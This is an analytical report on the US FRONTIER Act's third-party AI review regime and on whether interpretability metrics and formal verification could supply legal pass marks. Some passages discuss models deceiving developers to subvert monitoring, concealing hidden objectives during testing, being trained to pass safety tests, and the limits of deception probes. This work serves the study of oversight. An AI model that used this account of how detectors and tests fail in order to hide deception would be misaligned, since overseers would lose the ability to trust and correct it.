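The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require outside review of the largest AI developers. A company would count as a "very large frontier developer" if it had trained a model above the bill's computing threshold and, over the past three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Such a company would face two kinds of review.

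One is an annual compliance audit, which the bill also requires of somewhat smaller developers. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could do this work today, because it consists of comparing what the company did with what it had written down. But the company chooses the framework's risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so a company that promises less will find it easier to comply.

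The other review is the IVO's assessment, which is more demanding because the IVO must judge whether the framework is good enough. The IVO first needs a federal licence, and applies with a plan that sets out its metrics and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrective action and how it will keep up with changes in technology. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the IVO is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This standard is hard for an IVO to meet because it can recommend changes to a model but cannot order them.

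The company must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client, or within 90 days of becoming very large, whichever is later. It must then give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The clause does not mention the model's weights. An IVO that wanted to study the model's internal computations would have to argue that the weights were necessary, and if the company refused to share them, the IVO would have to describe that limitation in its report.

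Suppose the IVO delivers its report to both the company and the Under Secretary on 1 March. It found that the company's monitoring would miss requests in an uncommon language for help with a biological weapon, and it recommends a fix. The company has until 15 March to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. By 31 March the company must send the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. The next full report is due within six months. If the IVO determines before then that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to submit a supplemental report.

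If the company describes a fix that the IVO considers inadequate, the IVO can give an adverse opinion, which goes to the Under Secretary. The bill requires the company to be assessed and to respond, but no clause expressly requires it to carry out the recommendation or reach the acceptable level. The fines in this part of the bill, up to $1 million a day for each violation, are for failures such as not hiring an IVO, withholding access, missing a report or misrepresenting the facts in one. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so they might create a duty to fix the problem.

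### How much catastrophic risk is acceptable?

The IVO assesses the company against a benchmark of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

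The natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. If a model could cause several catastrophes with probabilities p₁, p₂, … and losses L₁, L₂, …, its expected loss is p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …, and the mitigation is acceptable when the expected benefit B is larger than that sum.

Suppose society expects $20 billion in benefits from a model whose only catastrophic risk is a 2% chance of a cyberattack that would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. It would pass even if the chance were 39%, with an expected loss of $19.5 billion. If a $1 million filter would cut the chance from 2% to 0.2%, it would reduce the expected loss by $900 million. But the definition gives the IVO no ground for insisting on the filter, because the benefits outweigh the risk without it. A court applying negligence law would normally consider whether the precaution was worth its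 cost, and this filter plainly would be.

The definition also treats equally dangerous models differently. Another model with the same 2% chance of the same attack, but only $500 million in expected benefits, would fail. A developer could therefore pass the test either by making its model safer or by making a better case for its usefulness. A hospital choosing between two models judged "acceptable" could not infer that they carried similar risks.

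The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count in the calculation, over what period, or whether to compare the model with having no model or with the next best one already on sale. It also doesn't provide a way to compare lives with money. Federal agencies put a dollar value on lives saved when they assess regulations, but the bill doesn't require an IVO to do the same. The IVO's report doesn't have to include an estimate of the model's benefits.

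The comparison also counts benefits more broadly than risks. Any anticipated benefit can count, but a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Twenty separate cyberattacks that each caused $900 million in damage would not count. The bill also limits catastrophic risk to certain kinds of incident, such as weapons assistance that is not publicly available, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

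The hardest number to find is the probability. In the example, the answer depends on whether the chance of the attack is nearer 2% or 40%, and for more destructive events it could depend on whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. The affirmative safety proposal by Wasil and colleagues also offered no way to turn test results into a probability. An IVO could reach a defensible view about whether the company's monitoring works, but its conclusion that the benefits outweigh the risk would be largely a matter of judgement, and the company chooses which licensed IVO makes that judgement.

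### When an IVO can lose its licence

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence for conduct such as submitting a misleading plan, departing from it significantly or losing its independence from the industry. An IVO would also lose its licence if technology had made its methods obsolete. The most unusual ground for revocation is that "models verified by the IVO" fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

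This clause is the only place where the bill refers to an IVO verifying a model, and the bill does not define "verified". Elsewhere the IVO assesses a framework, governance practices, monitoring and mitigation. The clause then makes an exception for an IVO that had reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, if the cause was that the company did not carry out that remedy. This exception would be unnecessary if a "verified" model were one that the IVO had found acceptable. A model can apparently be "verified" even if the IVO's report identified a serious deficiency in it, so the word seems to mean little more than "assessed".

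A catastrophe would not settle whether the IVO should lose its licence. Suppose the IVO found a company's mitigation acceptable, and a year later somebody used the model in a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage. If the chance of such an attack really was one in a thousand and the model was very beneficial, the original finding was correct and the attack was bad luck. New research might also show that the risk had been far higher than anyone believed, and the IVO would then have to lose its licence even though no harm had occurred and it had used the best methods available. The bill lets the Under Secretary consult expert panels on revocation, but it does not describe how to establish that a model "failed".

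This rule gives an IVO a reason to report every deficiency it can find and recommend a remedy for each, because doing so qualifies it for the exception. Some of this extra caution would be useful, but if every report listed forty deficiencies, the Under Secretary would learn little about which companies were dangerous.

The threat of revocation matters more because the bill gives a licensed IVO immunity from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill gives no similar immunity to the developer that paid for the assessment, even if the assessment was favourable.

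### Where the federal bill reaches the model

The bill's emergency powers deal most directly with the model itself. If an IVO determines that a company's model falls short of acceptable levels in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents such a risk. The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making that finding, but it lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Each violation of an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day.

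The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which is a weak limit on the Secretary's power to suspend models. A catastrophic risk is already a chance of future harm, so every such risk that exists today is literally present. A court would probably give "imminent" some meaning of its own, because otherwise the Secretary could suspend any model with a material chance of causing a catastrophe, including one whose benefits outweighed the danger.

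If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the final order must include a technical assessment that uses them, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any. The Secretary must also show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. A licensing rule would normally put that burden on the developer. Because the FRONTIER Act puts it on the Secretary, a model stays on the market when nobody can tell whether it is dangerous.

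The bill also requires developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours. One is when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This clause concerns the model's behaviour, and a company could often apply it by reading its logs, but it takes effect only after someone has noticed the deception.

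### From a 269-page draft to a bill in committee

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is a stand-alone measure drawn from the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released that earlier discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The 269-page draft combined mandatory third-party audits for frontier developers with provisions on the workforce and whistleblowers, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *US Federal*. It would also have overridden some state AI laws, for three years according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

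The sponsors narrowed the override before introducing the bill, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this change won the support of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. They could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits or verification of catastrophic risk. SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes no duty on developers. But a state could not limit licenses to models with proven safety properties on the ground that others might cause a catastrophe.

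The bill is not law. It was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and was still there in September. In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a committee vote on a bipartisan AI proposal and said it might not come until 2027 (Mark, *No AI regulation until next year*, 2026).

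### Is "verification" the right word?

Supporters argue that a statute with a detailed test for AI models would soon be out of date. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that independent experts could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". Obernolte made a similar case for the federal bill in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying that regulation must keep pace with AI without undermining innovation. Under SB 813, California's agency must regularly review its criteria, and under the federal bill, an IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. There is a separate dispute over whether private bodies should choose those methods at all.

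There is also good reason to examine the developer, because no test of a model can establish whether a thief could copy its weights, staff use an unreleased version without supervision, or anyone would respond to an alarm. These weaknesses can lead to catastrophe even if the model has passed every test, and an auditor can find them by ordinary methods such as interviewing staff and reading records.

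The case against the label is that a review of controls leaves out much of what people expect "verification" to cover. When the Assembly committee discussed a version of SB 813 whose audits covered the system or model itself, it cited two cases in which people found a fault by examining what a system produced. One was ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, and the other was the discovery in 2020 that Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured white faces. An auditor working under the definition in the signed law could have approved both companies' procedures and missed both faults.

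Some supporters of outside review want more than a check on controls. The committee quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. He proposes that qualified third parties test powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that the government be able to block the release of models that fail. He compares this to the technical tests that aircraft must pass. Anthropic's accompanying framework is closer to the FRONTIER Act. It would give an independent evaluator access to the developer's most capable models, but the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's own risk report.

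Testing the model instead would require methods that regulators may not have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework, apparently OpenAI's, depends on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist" for its risk evaluations and third-party audits. The objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, under which applicants for an IVO licence must supply methods "adequate to ensure" acceptable risk. The bill has no provision for what happens if nobody has such methods. The Under Secretary would have to either refuse every applicant, in which case no company would have to hire an IVO, or accept methods that fall short of the statute.

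The bill does require an IVO to describe the scope of its work, its methods and any limits on its access, so a reader of the full report could find out what the IVO had checked, but someone who saw only the word "verified" in an advertisement could not. SB 813 requires the agency to post a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but neither text restricts how a developer may advertise an assessment. General consumer protection law would apply, and a regulator could argue that a company misled its customers by calling a model verified when the reviewer had examined only the company's procedures. The company could reply that the FRONTIER Act uses the word that way.

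## Can interpretability be measured well enough to set a pass mark?

Researchers can measure several things that make a model easier to understand, but no measurement yet works as a general pass mark for "interpretable". The scores often disagree, and some change a lot when a detail of the procedure changes. They are most useful for a narrow claim about a particular model. The measurements fall into four groups.

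| Test | What the assessor does | Number it yields | What a pass mark would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and sparsity | Counts a model's rules, weights or connections | A count, or the share of weights that are zero | How much there is to read |
| Human prediction | Asks people who have studied the model to predict its outputs for new inputs | The share they get right, corrected for chance | Whether a certain audience can anticipate the model |
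| Faithfulness of explanations | Removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and records how the output changes | An area under a curve | Whether the explanation picks out inputs that matter |
| Causal tests on internals | Disables or replaces parts of the model and records how the output changes | The share of the model's behaviour that the chosen parts reproduce | Whether those parts do the work |

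### Size and sparsity

Counting is the easiest test. Two assessors who count the questions in a decision tree will get the same answer, so a court could easily enforce a statute that capped the tree at 30 questions. For a neural network, researchers instead look for a circuit, a small subset of the network's parts that carries out one task, and count its parts or connections.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits smaller by training small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks they wrote, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the error below a set level, then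 counted the remaining connections. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had only 12 parts and 9 connections, and the researchers could explain how it worked from start to finish. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), people can also interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

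The drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A strict legal cap on circuit size would therefore ban frontier models in practice. Gao and colleagues also call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

An easier way to make a model sparse is to train a dense one and then delete its less important weights, which is called pruning. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning makes image classifiers easier to understand. Deleting 70% of the weights doubled a measure of how cleanly the remaining weights split into groups, from 0.27 to 0.54. But the circuits behind individual decisions, such as recognising an alligator, did not shrink. On average, they used 15% of the model's parts in the dense model and between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage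 points more in the pruned models. The pruned circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. If a statute based its pass mark on the number of zero weights, a developer could meet it by pruning a model without making its decisions any easier to follow.

### Human prediction

Simulatability tests, in which people try to predict a model's outputs, come closest to measuring understanding in the ordinary sense, but their scores are only meaningful when compared with what guessing would achieve. If a lender's model approves 90% of applicants, someone who answers "approve" every time will be right 90% of the time. Loan officers who study the model and correctly predict 93% of its decisions on new applications have therefore beaten that guess by only three percentage points.

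Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It equals (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the chance agreement. If a lender approves 90% of applicants and its officers predict approval 90% of the time, c is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If 93% of their predictions are correct, kappa is (0.93 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.61. For a lender that approves half its applicants, the same 93% would give a kappa of 0.86. A statute that required 93% correct predictions would therefore be much easier to satisfy for a lender that approves nearly everyone.

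The score also depends on who takes the test and how long they study. Officers who had worked with the model for a year might predict it well from experience, without understanding why it behaves as it does. An assessor would need a control group with the same experience but no access to the explanation. The test can also miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one case out of 10,000, a test with 200 cases has a 98% chance of including no case where it misbehaves.

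Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that people who understand a network's internals can predict surprising behaviour. They studied how a sparse model closes a list with either one bracket or two. The circuit tracked how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model use too few brackets, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment had the opposite effect. However, these were experts predicting the behaviour of a model they had trained themselves. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, an assessor could cover only a tiny part of what a chatbot does.

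### Faithfulness of explanations

A developer that relies on an explanation method can test whether its explanations are faithful. In the deletion test, a common check for image classifiers, the assessor removes pixels in the order of importance given by the explanation and records the model's confidence in its original answer. If the ranking is right, confidence drops quickly and the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

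These scores reflect the model as well as the explanation. Zhang found that pruned models got better deletion scores than the dense model, which would normally suggest better explanations. But the pruned models also lost confidence when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. They were more fragile, and a regulator who set a deletion score in advance as the pass mark would reward that fragility. Comparing each explanation with a random ranking of the same image's pixels, as Zhang did, helps to separate the quality of the explanation from the fragility of the model.

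*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* uses expert ratings instead, because the properties it considers have no measurements that work for every explanation method. The authors divide faithfulness into three parts: whether an explanation includes only inputs that influenced the output, leaves out only irrelevant inputs, and covers the model's full rationale. They also consider robustness, such as whether similar cases get similar explanations, and complexity, such as whether the explanation is short. They rate each explanation method from 1 to 5 on each property and divide the rating by 5.

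Each property then gets a weight for each article of the AI Act: 1 if the authors think the article makes it mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if the article partly requires it. Within each group of properties, the score is a weighted average:

group score = sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights

The overall score is the plain average of the group scores. A method gets zero if it cannot give the kind of explanation the article requires. For example, a method that describes only a model's general tendencies gets zero under Article 86 because it cannot explain why a particular person was refused.

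SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, is the highest-scoring method for Article 86. It is rated 5 on both required parts of faithfulness, 4 on both required parts of robustness, and 3 on brevity. These ratings give group scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and an overall score of 0.8.

Anchors, a method that produces a short if-then rule for each decision, ranks second with a score of 0.68. It gets only 1 out of 5 for stability, which the paper treats as mandatory under Article 86, but its 5 for brevity makes up for that. A court would not normally let a company offset the breach of one mandatory requirement by doing well on another. Even a method with the lowest rating on every criterion would score 0.2.

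The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence of compliance. ChatGPT drafted them, and the authors revised every one after reviewing the literature. The ratings are relative, so a 5 means that a method did well against the others on the list, not that it is accurate enough for the law. A method also keeps the same rating whatever model it explains, although the Act applies to particular systems. The authors found that the rankings held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in the same way. Lowering one of Anchors' faithfulness ratings from 3 to 2 would cut its overall score to 0.64 and drop it from second place to fifth. The authors say that the scores are not proof of compliance and offer them as a way to choose promising methods, which is a sensible use.

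### Causal tests on internals

In causal tests, researchers intervene in the model. Ablation disables a part, often by fixing its activation (the signal it produces) at zero or at its average value. Activation patching replaces the activation with the one the same part produced for a different input. Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researcher also runs a version with the names swapped, then copies one part's activation from that run into the original run. If the answer changes, the part probably helps carry information about the names.

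The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, standardises tests of this kind across four tasks and five models. To score a circuit, they patch everything outside it and calculate:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term measures how much more likely the model is to give one answer than another. "Empty" refers to the model with every part patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone behaves like the full model. The final measure is how far the scores for circuits of different sizes lie from 1 overall, so 0 is a perfect result.

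Circuits chosen at random scored about 0.7. On the sentences with names, the best methods scored 0.03 or less, which is strong evidence that they find something real. The best score on harder school science questions was 0.18. Scores also depended heavily on the method. Patching connections one at a time scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, where a faster approximation scored 0.02. Two likely reasons are that the slower method had fewer examples to work with and that removing many connections together can have a different effect from the sum of removing each one separately.

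Mueller and colleagues also use a second score, which rewards circuits for including parts that improve performance, whereas the score above counts any part with a strong effect. They regard both as valid for different purposes. A statute that required a "faithful circuit" would have to specify which score to use, and also which alternative inputs, because those inputs largely define the task.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether researchers have found where a model represents a particular concept. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one. If a model does the same, and a researcher replaces its carry signal with the signal from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best methods achieved the expected result in at most 65% of cases for Llama 3.1, and did no better than chance for Gemma-2. The models may do addition in some other way, or the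 methods may be too crude to find the signal. A regulator could not tell which from the low score alone. Better tools can also raise a score without any change to the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods able to find more complicated representations scored substantially higher on the concept tests.

High scores can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced OpenAI's small circuits and then tried the same pruning procedure on a nonsense task, in which the model had to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The procedure produced a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learnt this task. An ordinary task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. The procedure had apparently assembled a new circuit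 from the model's parts instead of finding one that the model used.

In another experiment, Drori extracted circuits using only sentences about one man and one woman. The full model was also right 81% of the time on sentences about two people of the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits got nearly all of these wrong. Drori blames the pruning procedure and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar fault in another popular tool. In a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew, the tool could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but not its computation.

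### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

A developer might also try to show that it understands its model by listing the concepts the model represents. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular way to make such a list. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then label each feature according to the text that activates it. A linear probe is a simpler tool, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples to detect one concept.

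If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, detectors built on their features should work well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared such detectors with ordinary ones on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. The SAE detectors did better on only 2.2% of the datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, that share rose to 19.6% when the SAE detectors could use every word of the text instead of just the last, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary detectors were given a comparable improvement.

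The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. An assessor who tested only in English would have certified the feature.

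*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some components were fixed at random values, or kept close to them, and the rest were trained. On a standard measure of how well people can interpret the features, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. In artificial data with known true features, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation. The paper concludes that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that an SAE has learnt meaningful features. If a statute set the pass mark at 0.85 on the interpretability measure, both the trained and the partly random versions would pass.

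Mueller and colleagues likewise found that SAE features were no better than the model's own neurons for locating concepts. This is partly good news, because the neurons are already part of the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that some neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and used those neurons to trace circuits directly.

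### The audit gap and a proposal for minimum scores

Seth and Sankarapu make the most concrete proposal for turning tests on internals into pass marks. They start from what they call the audit gap, which arises when the evidence a law accepts assumes more access to a model than independent verifiers can get. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers to report on catastrophic risks, but an outsider who sees only outputs and documents cannot check whether a model has a hidden objective. They rank levels of access from querying the model, through reading its documentation and seeing some of its internal signals, to having all its weights and training data, with verification by the state at the top.

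They find some gap in each of their seven main cases and extend those cases to an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. The inventory is weak evidence about any particular law because they checked only four of the 21 against the primary text. They used secondary sources for the rest, including Article 14 of the AI Act. They work at Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company that could benefit if regulators asked for more evidence of this kind.

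Seth and Sankarapu's distinction between bounded claims and claims of absence does not depend on the inventory. Testing outputs is enough to support a bounded claim, such as that a model's error rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points, or to show that a model has a certain capability. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, similarly argue that regulators should rely more on validating outputs where explanation is infeasible. But during testing a model could conceal an objective or a tendency to deceive, so Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from the model's internals for claims that these are absent.

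One proposal is a voluntary pilot in which a developer makes a testable claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier tries to reproduce the developer's evidence in a secure computing environment, within a fixed computing budget, and publishes the result even if the attempt fails. The evidence must meet three minimum standards, which the developer cannot lower through negotiation.

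The developer must supply a linear probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on scenarios involving concealment that were not used to train it. This minimum draws on an earlier study in which deception probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999.

Ablating the parts that supposedly cause the refusals must also have an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose the model refuses 96% of dangerous requests on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points between test runs. Ablation would then have to lower the refusal rate to 93% or less. But if the standard deviation were only 0.2 points, a drop of 0.3 points would be enough, so a very consistent model could pass even if the ablated parts hardly affect its refusals. The proposal does not specify whether the standard deviation is across prompts, runs or something else.

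Finally, the relevant probe direction or circuit must be stronger after safety training than before it, which is meant to show that the training produced the mechanism. Any increase is enough to pass, however small, but a safe model might fail if its safety training used a mechanism that already existed.

The pilot suits bounded claims better than claims that something is absent, because a verifier must be able to decide the developer's claim on a set of test cases. Test cases cannot settle a claim such as "this model has no hidden objective." The example about biological weapons concerns refusal, while the 0.95 floor comes from research on deception, and the proposal doesn't explain why the same number should suit both.

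Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that a probe or ablation result could be reproducible without revealing how the model produces the behaviour. Regulators would then have replaced one kind of weak evidence with another that looks more scientific. Seth and Sankarapu reply that agreement among three kinds of evidence is more convincing than any one of them, and that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. Agreement does help, but all three results come from the same developer's data and code, so they could share the same mistake. A developer might also train a model to pass the tests, a risk the authors acknowledge.

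Scale is a further limit. The paper considers probes and smaller patching experiments feasible today in secure environments for models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Full patching on models with more than 405 billion weights is still an aspiration, and comparing a model before and after training requires an earlier version that developers may not want to share. The largest models, where hidden objectives would matter most, are therefore the hardest to test. The paper says its position would need substantial revision if pilots over two to three years showed that internal evidence was no better than good output tests at separating aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

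### What a 95% detector would find

Even an excellent detector may be hard to turn into a pass mark. In the study of deception probes that Seth and Sankarapu cite, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Suppose a detector catches 95%, and one in 10,000 of a model's answers is deceptive. Out of a million answers:

- 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 95 of them
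- 999,900 are honest, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Of the detector's 10,094 flags, 95 are correct, or about 0.9%. If one answer in 100 were deceptive, about 49% of the flags would be correct. The detector and its AUROC are the same in both cases, so a statute that fixes only the AUROC doesn't determine how likely a flag is to be correct. Nobody knows the true rate of deception in advance, since the purpose of the detector is to find out.

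A much worse detector than this one can also have an AUROC of 0.95. If the scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with that AUROC catches only about half of deceptive answers when it flags 1% of honest ones.

The simplest rule, that a model fails if the detector flags any of its answers, would fail every model, because even an honest one would get about 10,000 flags in a million answers. A rule based on the number of flags would not work much better, because the model in the example gets about 94 more flags than an honest one, and chance alone makes the total vary by about 100. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. To establish that with 95% confidence, an assessor would need to test roughly 30,000 honest answers without a false alarm.

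The detector is still useful for deciding what to investigate. About one in 106 flagged answers would be deceptive, compared with one in 10,000 answers overall. A statute could therefore require developers to investigate flagged answers, and could base any penalty on the findings. If the statute also sets a minimum score for the detector, it should specify the share of deceptive answers the detector must catch at a stated false-alarm rate, and the kinds of text and languages the test must cover.

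## Can "verified" mean mathematically proved?

A detector that performs well on a million answers can still miss the next one. Formal verification would rule out such misses for every input the proof covers. A statute could reserve the word "verified" for models with a proof. That definition would be much narrower than the one in American bills, which use "verification" to mean third-party audits. Researchers can already prove precisely stated properties of small networks, but not of frontier models. For some of the harms that worry legislators most, nobody has yet specified what a proof would have to show.

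### What a proof about a network claims

Proofs about networks take this form:

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has property P

Here f is the network with its exact weights. For a lending model, X might contain every applicant who earns more than $100,000 and has never missed a payment, and P might be that the model puts their risk of default below 10%. The proof would not cover an applicant with one missed payment. It would also stop applying if the developer retrained the model, because changing the weights changes f.

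A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it can certify every true one. A verifier that is sound but incomplete will sometimes return "unknown" for a claim that is true.

This can happen even with a network that has only two inputs, a and b, and one output:

y = 2·ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) + 0.1

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose the law requires y to be above 0. The simplest verifier uses interval arithmetic, which calculates the lowest and highest values each step could produce. The table shows this calculation for a narrow set of inputs and a wider one.

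| Step | a in [0.4, 0.6], b in [0.1, 0.3] | a in [0.2, 0.8], b in [0, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|
| a − b | [0.1, 0.5] | [−0.3, 0.8] |
| 2·ReLU(a − b) | [0.2, 1.0] | [0, 1.6] |
| a + b − 1 | [−0.5, −0.1] | [−0.8, 0.3] |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | [0, 0.3] |
| y | [0.3, 1.1] | [−0.2, 1.7] |

For the narrow set, the verifier proves the claim by showing that y cannot fall below 0.3. For the wider set, it shows only that y is at least −0.2, which is not enough to prove the claim. The claim is still true there, because the actual minimum is 0.1. The verifier's bound is too low because interval arithmetic combines the lowest value of the first term with the highest value of the second, and no input produces both. The first term is lowest when a is no larger than b, while the second is highest when a is 0.8 and b is 0.5.

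A more thorough verifier could split the range of a at 0.55 and 0.65 and repeat the calculation for each slice. It would find that y is at least 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1 in the three slices, which proves the claim. The best current verifiers use a refined version of this method, called branch and bound.

If a law allowed only networks "verified" to keep y above 0, this network would fail with one sound verifier and pass with another. A developer could try different tools until one passed it. This would do no harm if the law accepted only sound tools, because a sound tool cannot pass a network that violates the requirement. If a tool answered "unknown", the evidence would count as inconclusive, and the clause's rule on who loses in that case would apply.

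### What verifiers can settle today

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit, often a few minutes or less. A verifier settles a problem by proving the claim or finding a counterexample, an input that violates the claim. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

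A deliberately basic verifier, which looks for a counterexample and then tries to bound the output without splitting the inputs, found only 544 proofs. So for more than 1,400 true claims, whether the network counted as verified depended on the tool used.

The 94% figure applies to the problems chosen for the competition, not to all the questions a regulator might ask. Researchers proposed problems that suited the format, and the competing teams voted on which to include in the main track. Most of the claims concern robustness, meaning that a small change to an input cannot change the answer. The table gives the winner's results on six groups of problems.

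| Networks | Number of weights | Claim | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable turn advice for a range of aircraft positions | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 proved, 662 refuted, of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to pixels do not change the class | 123 proved, of 200 |
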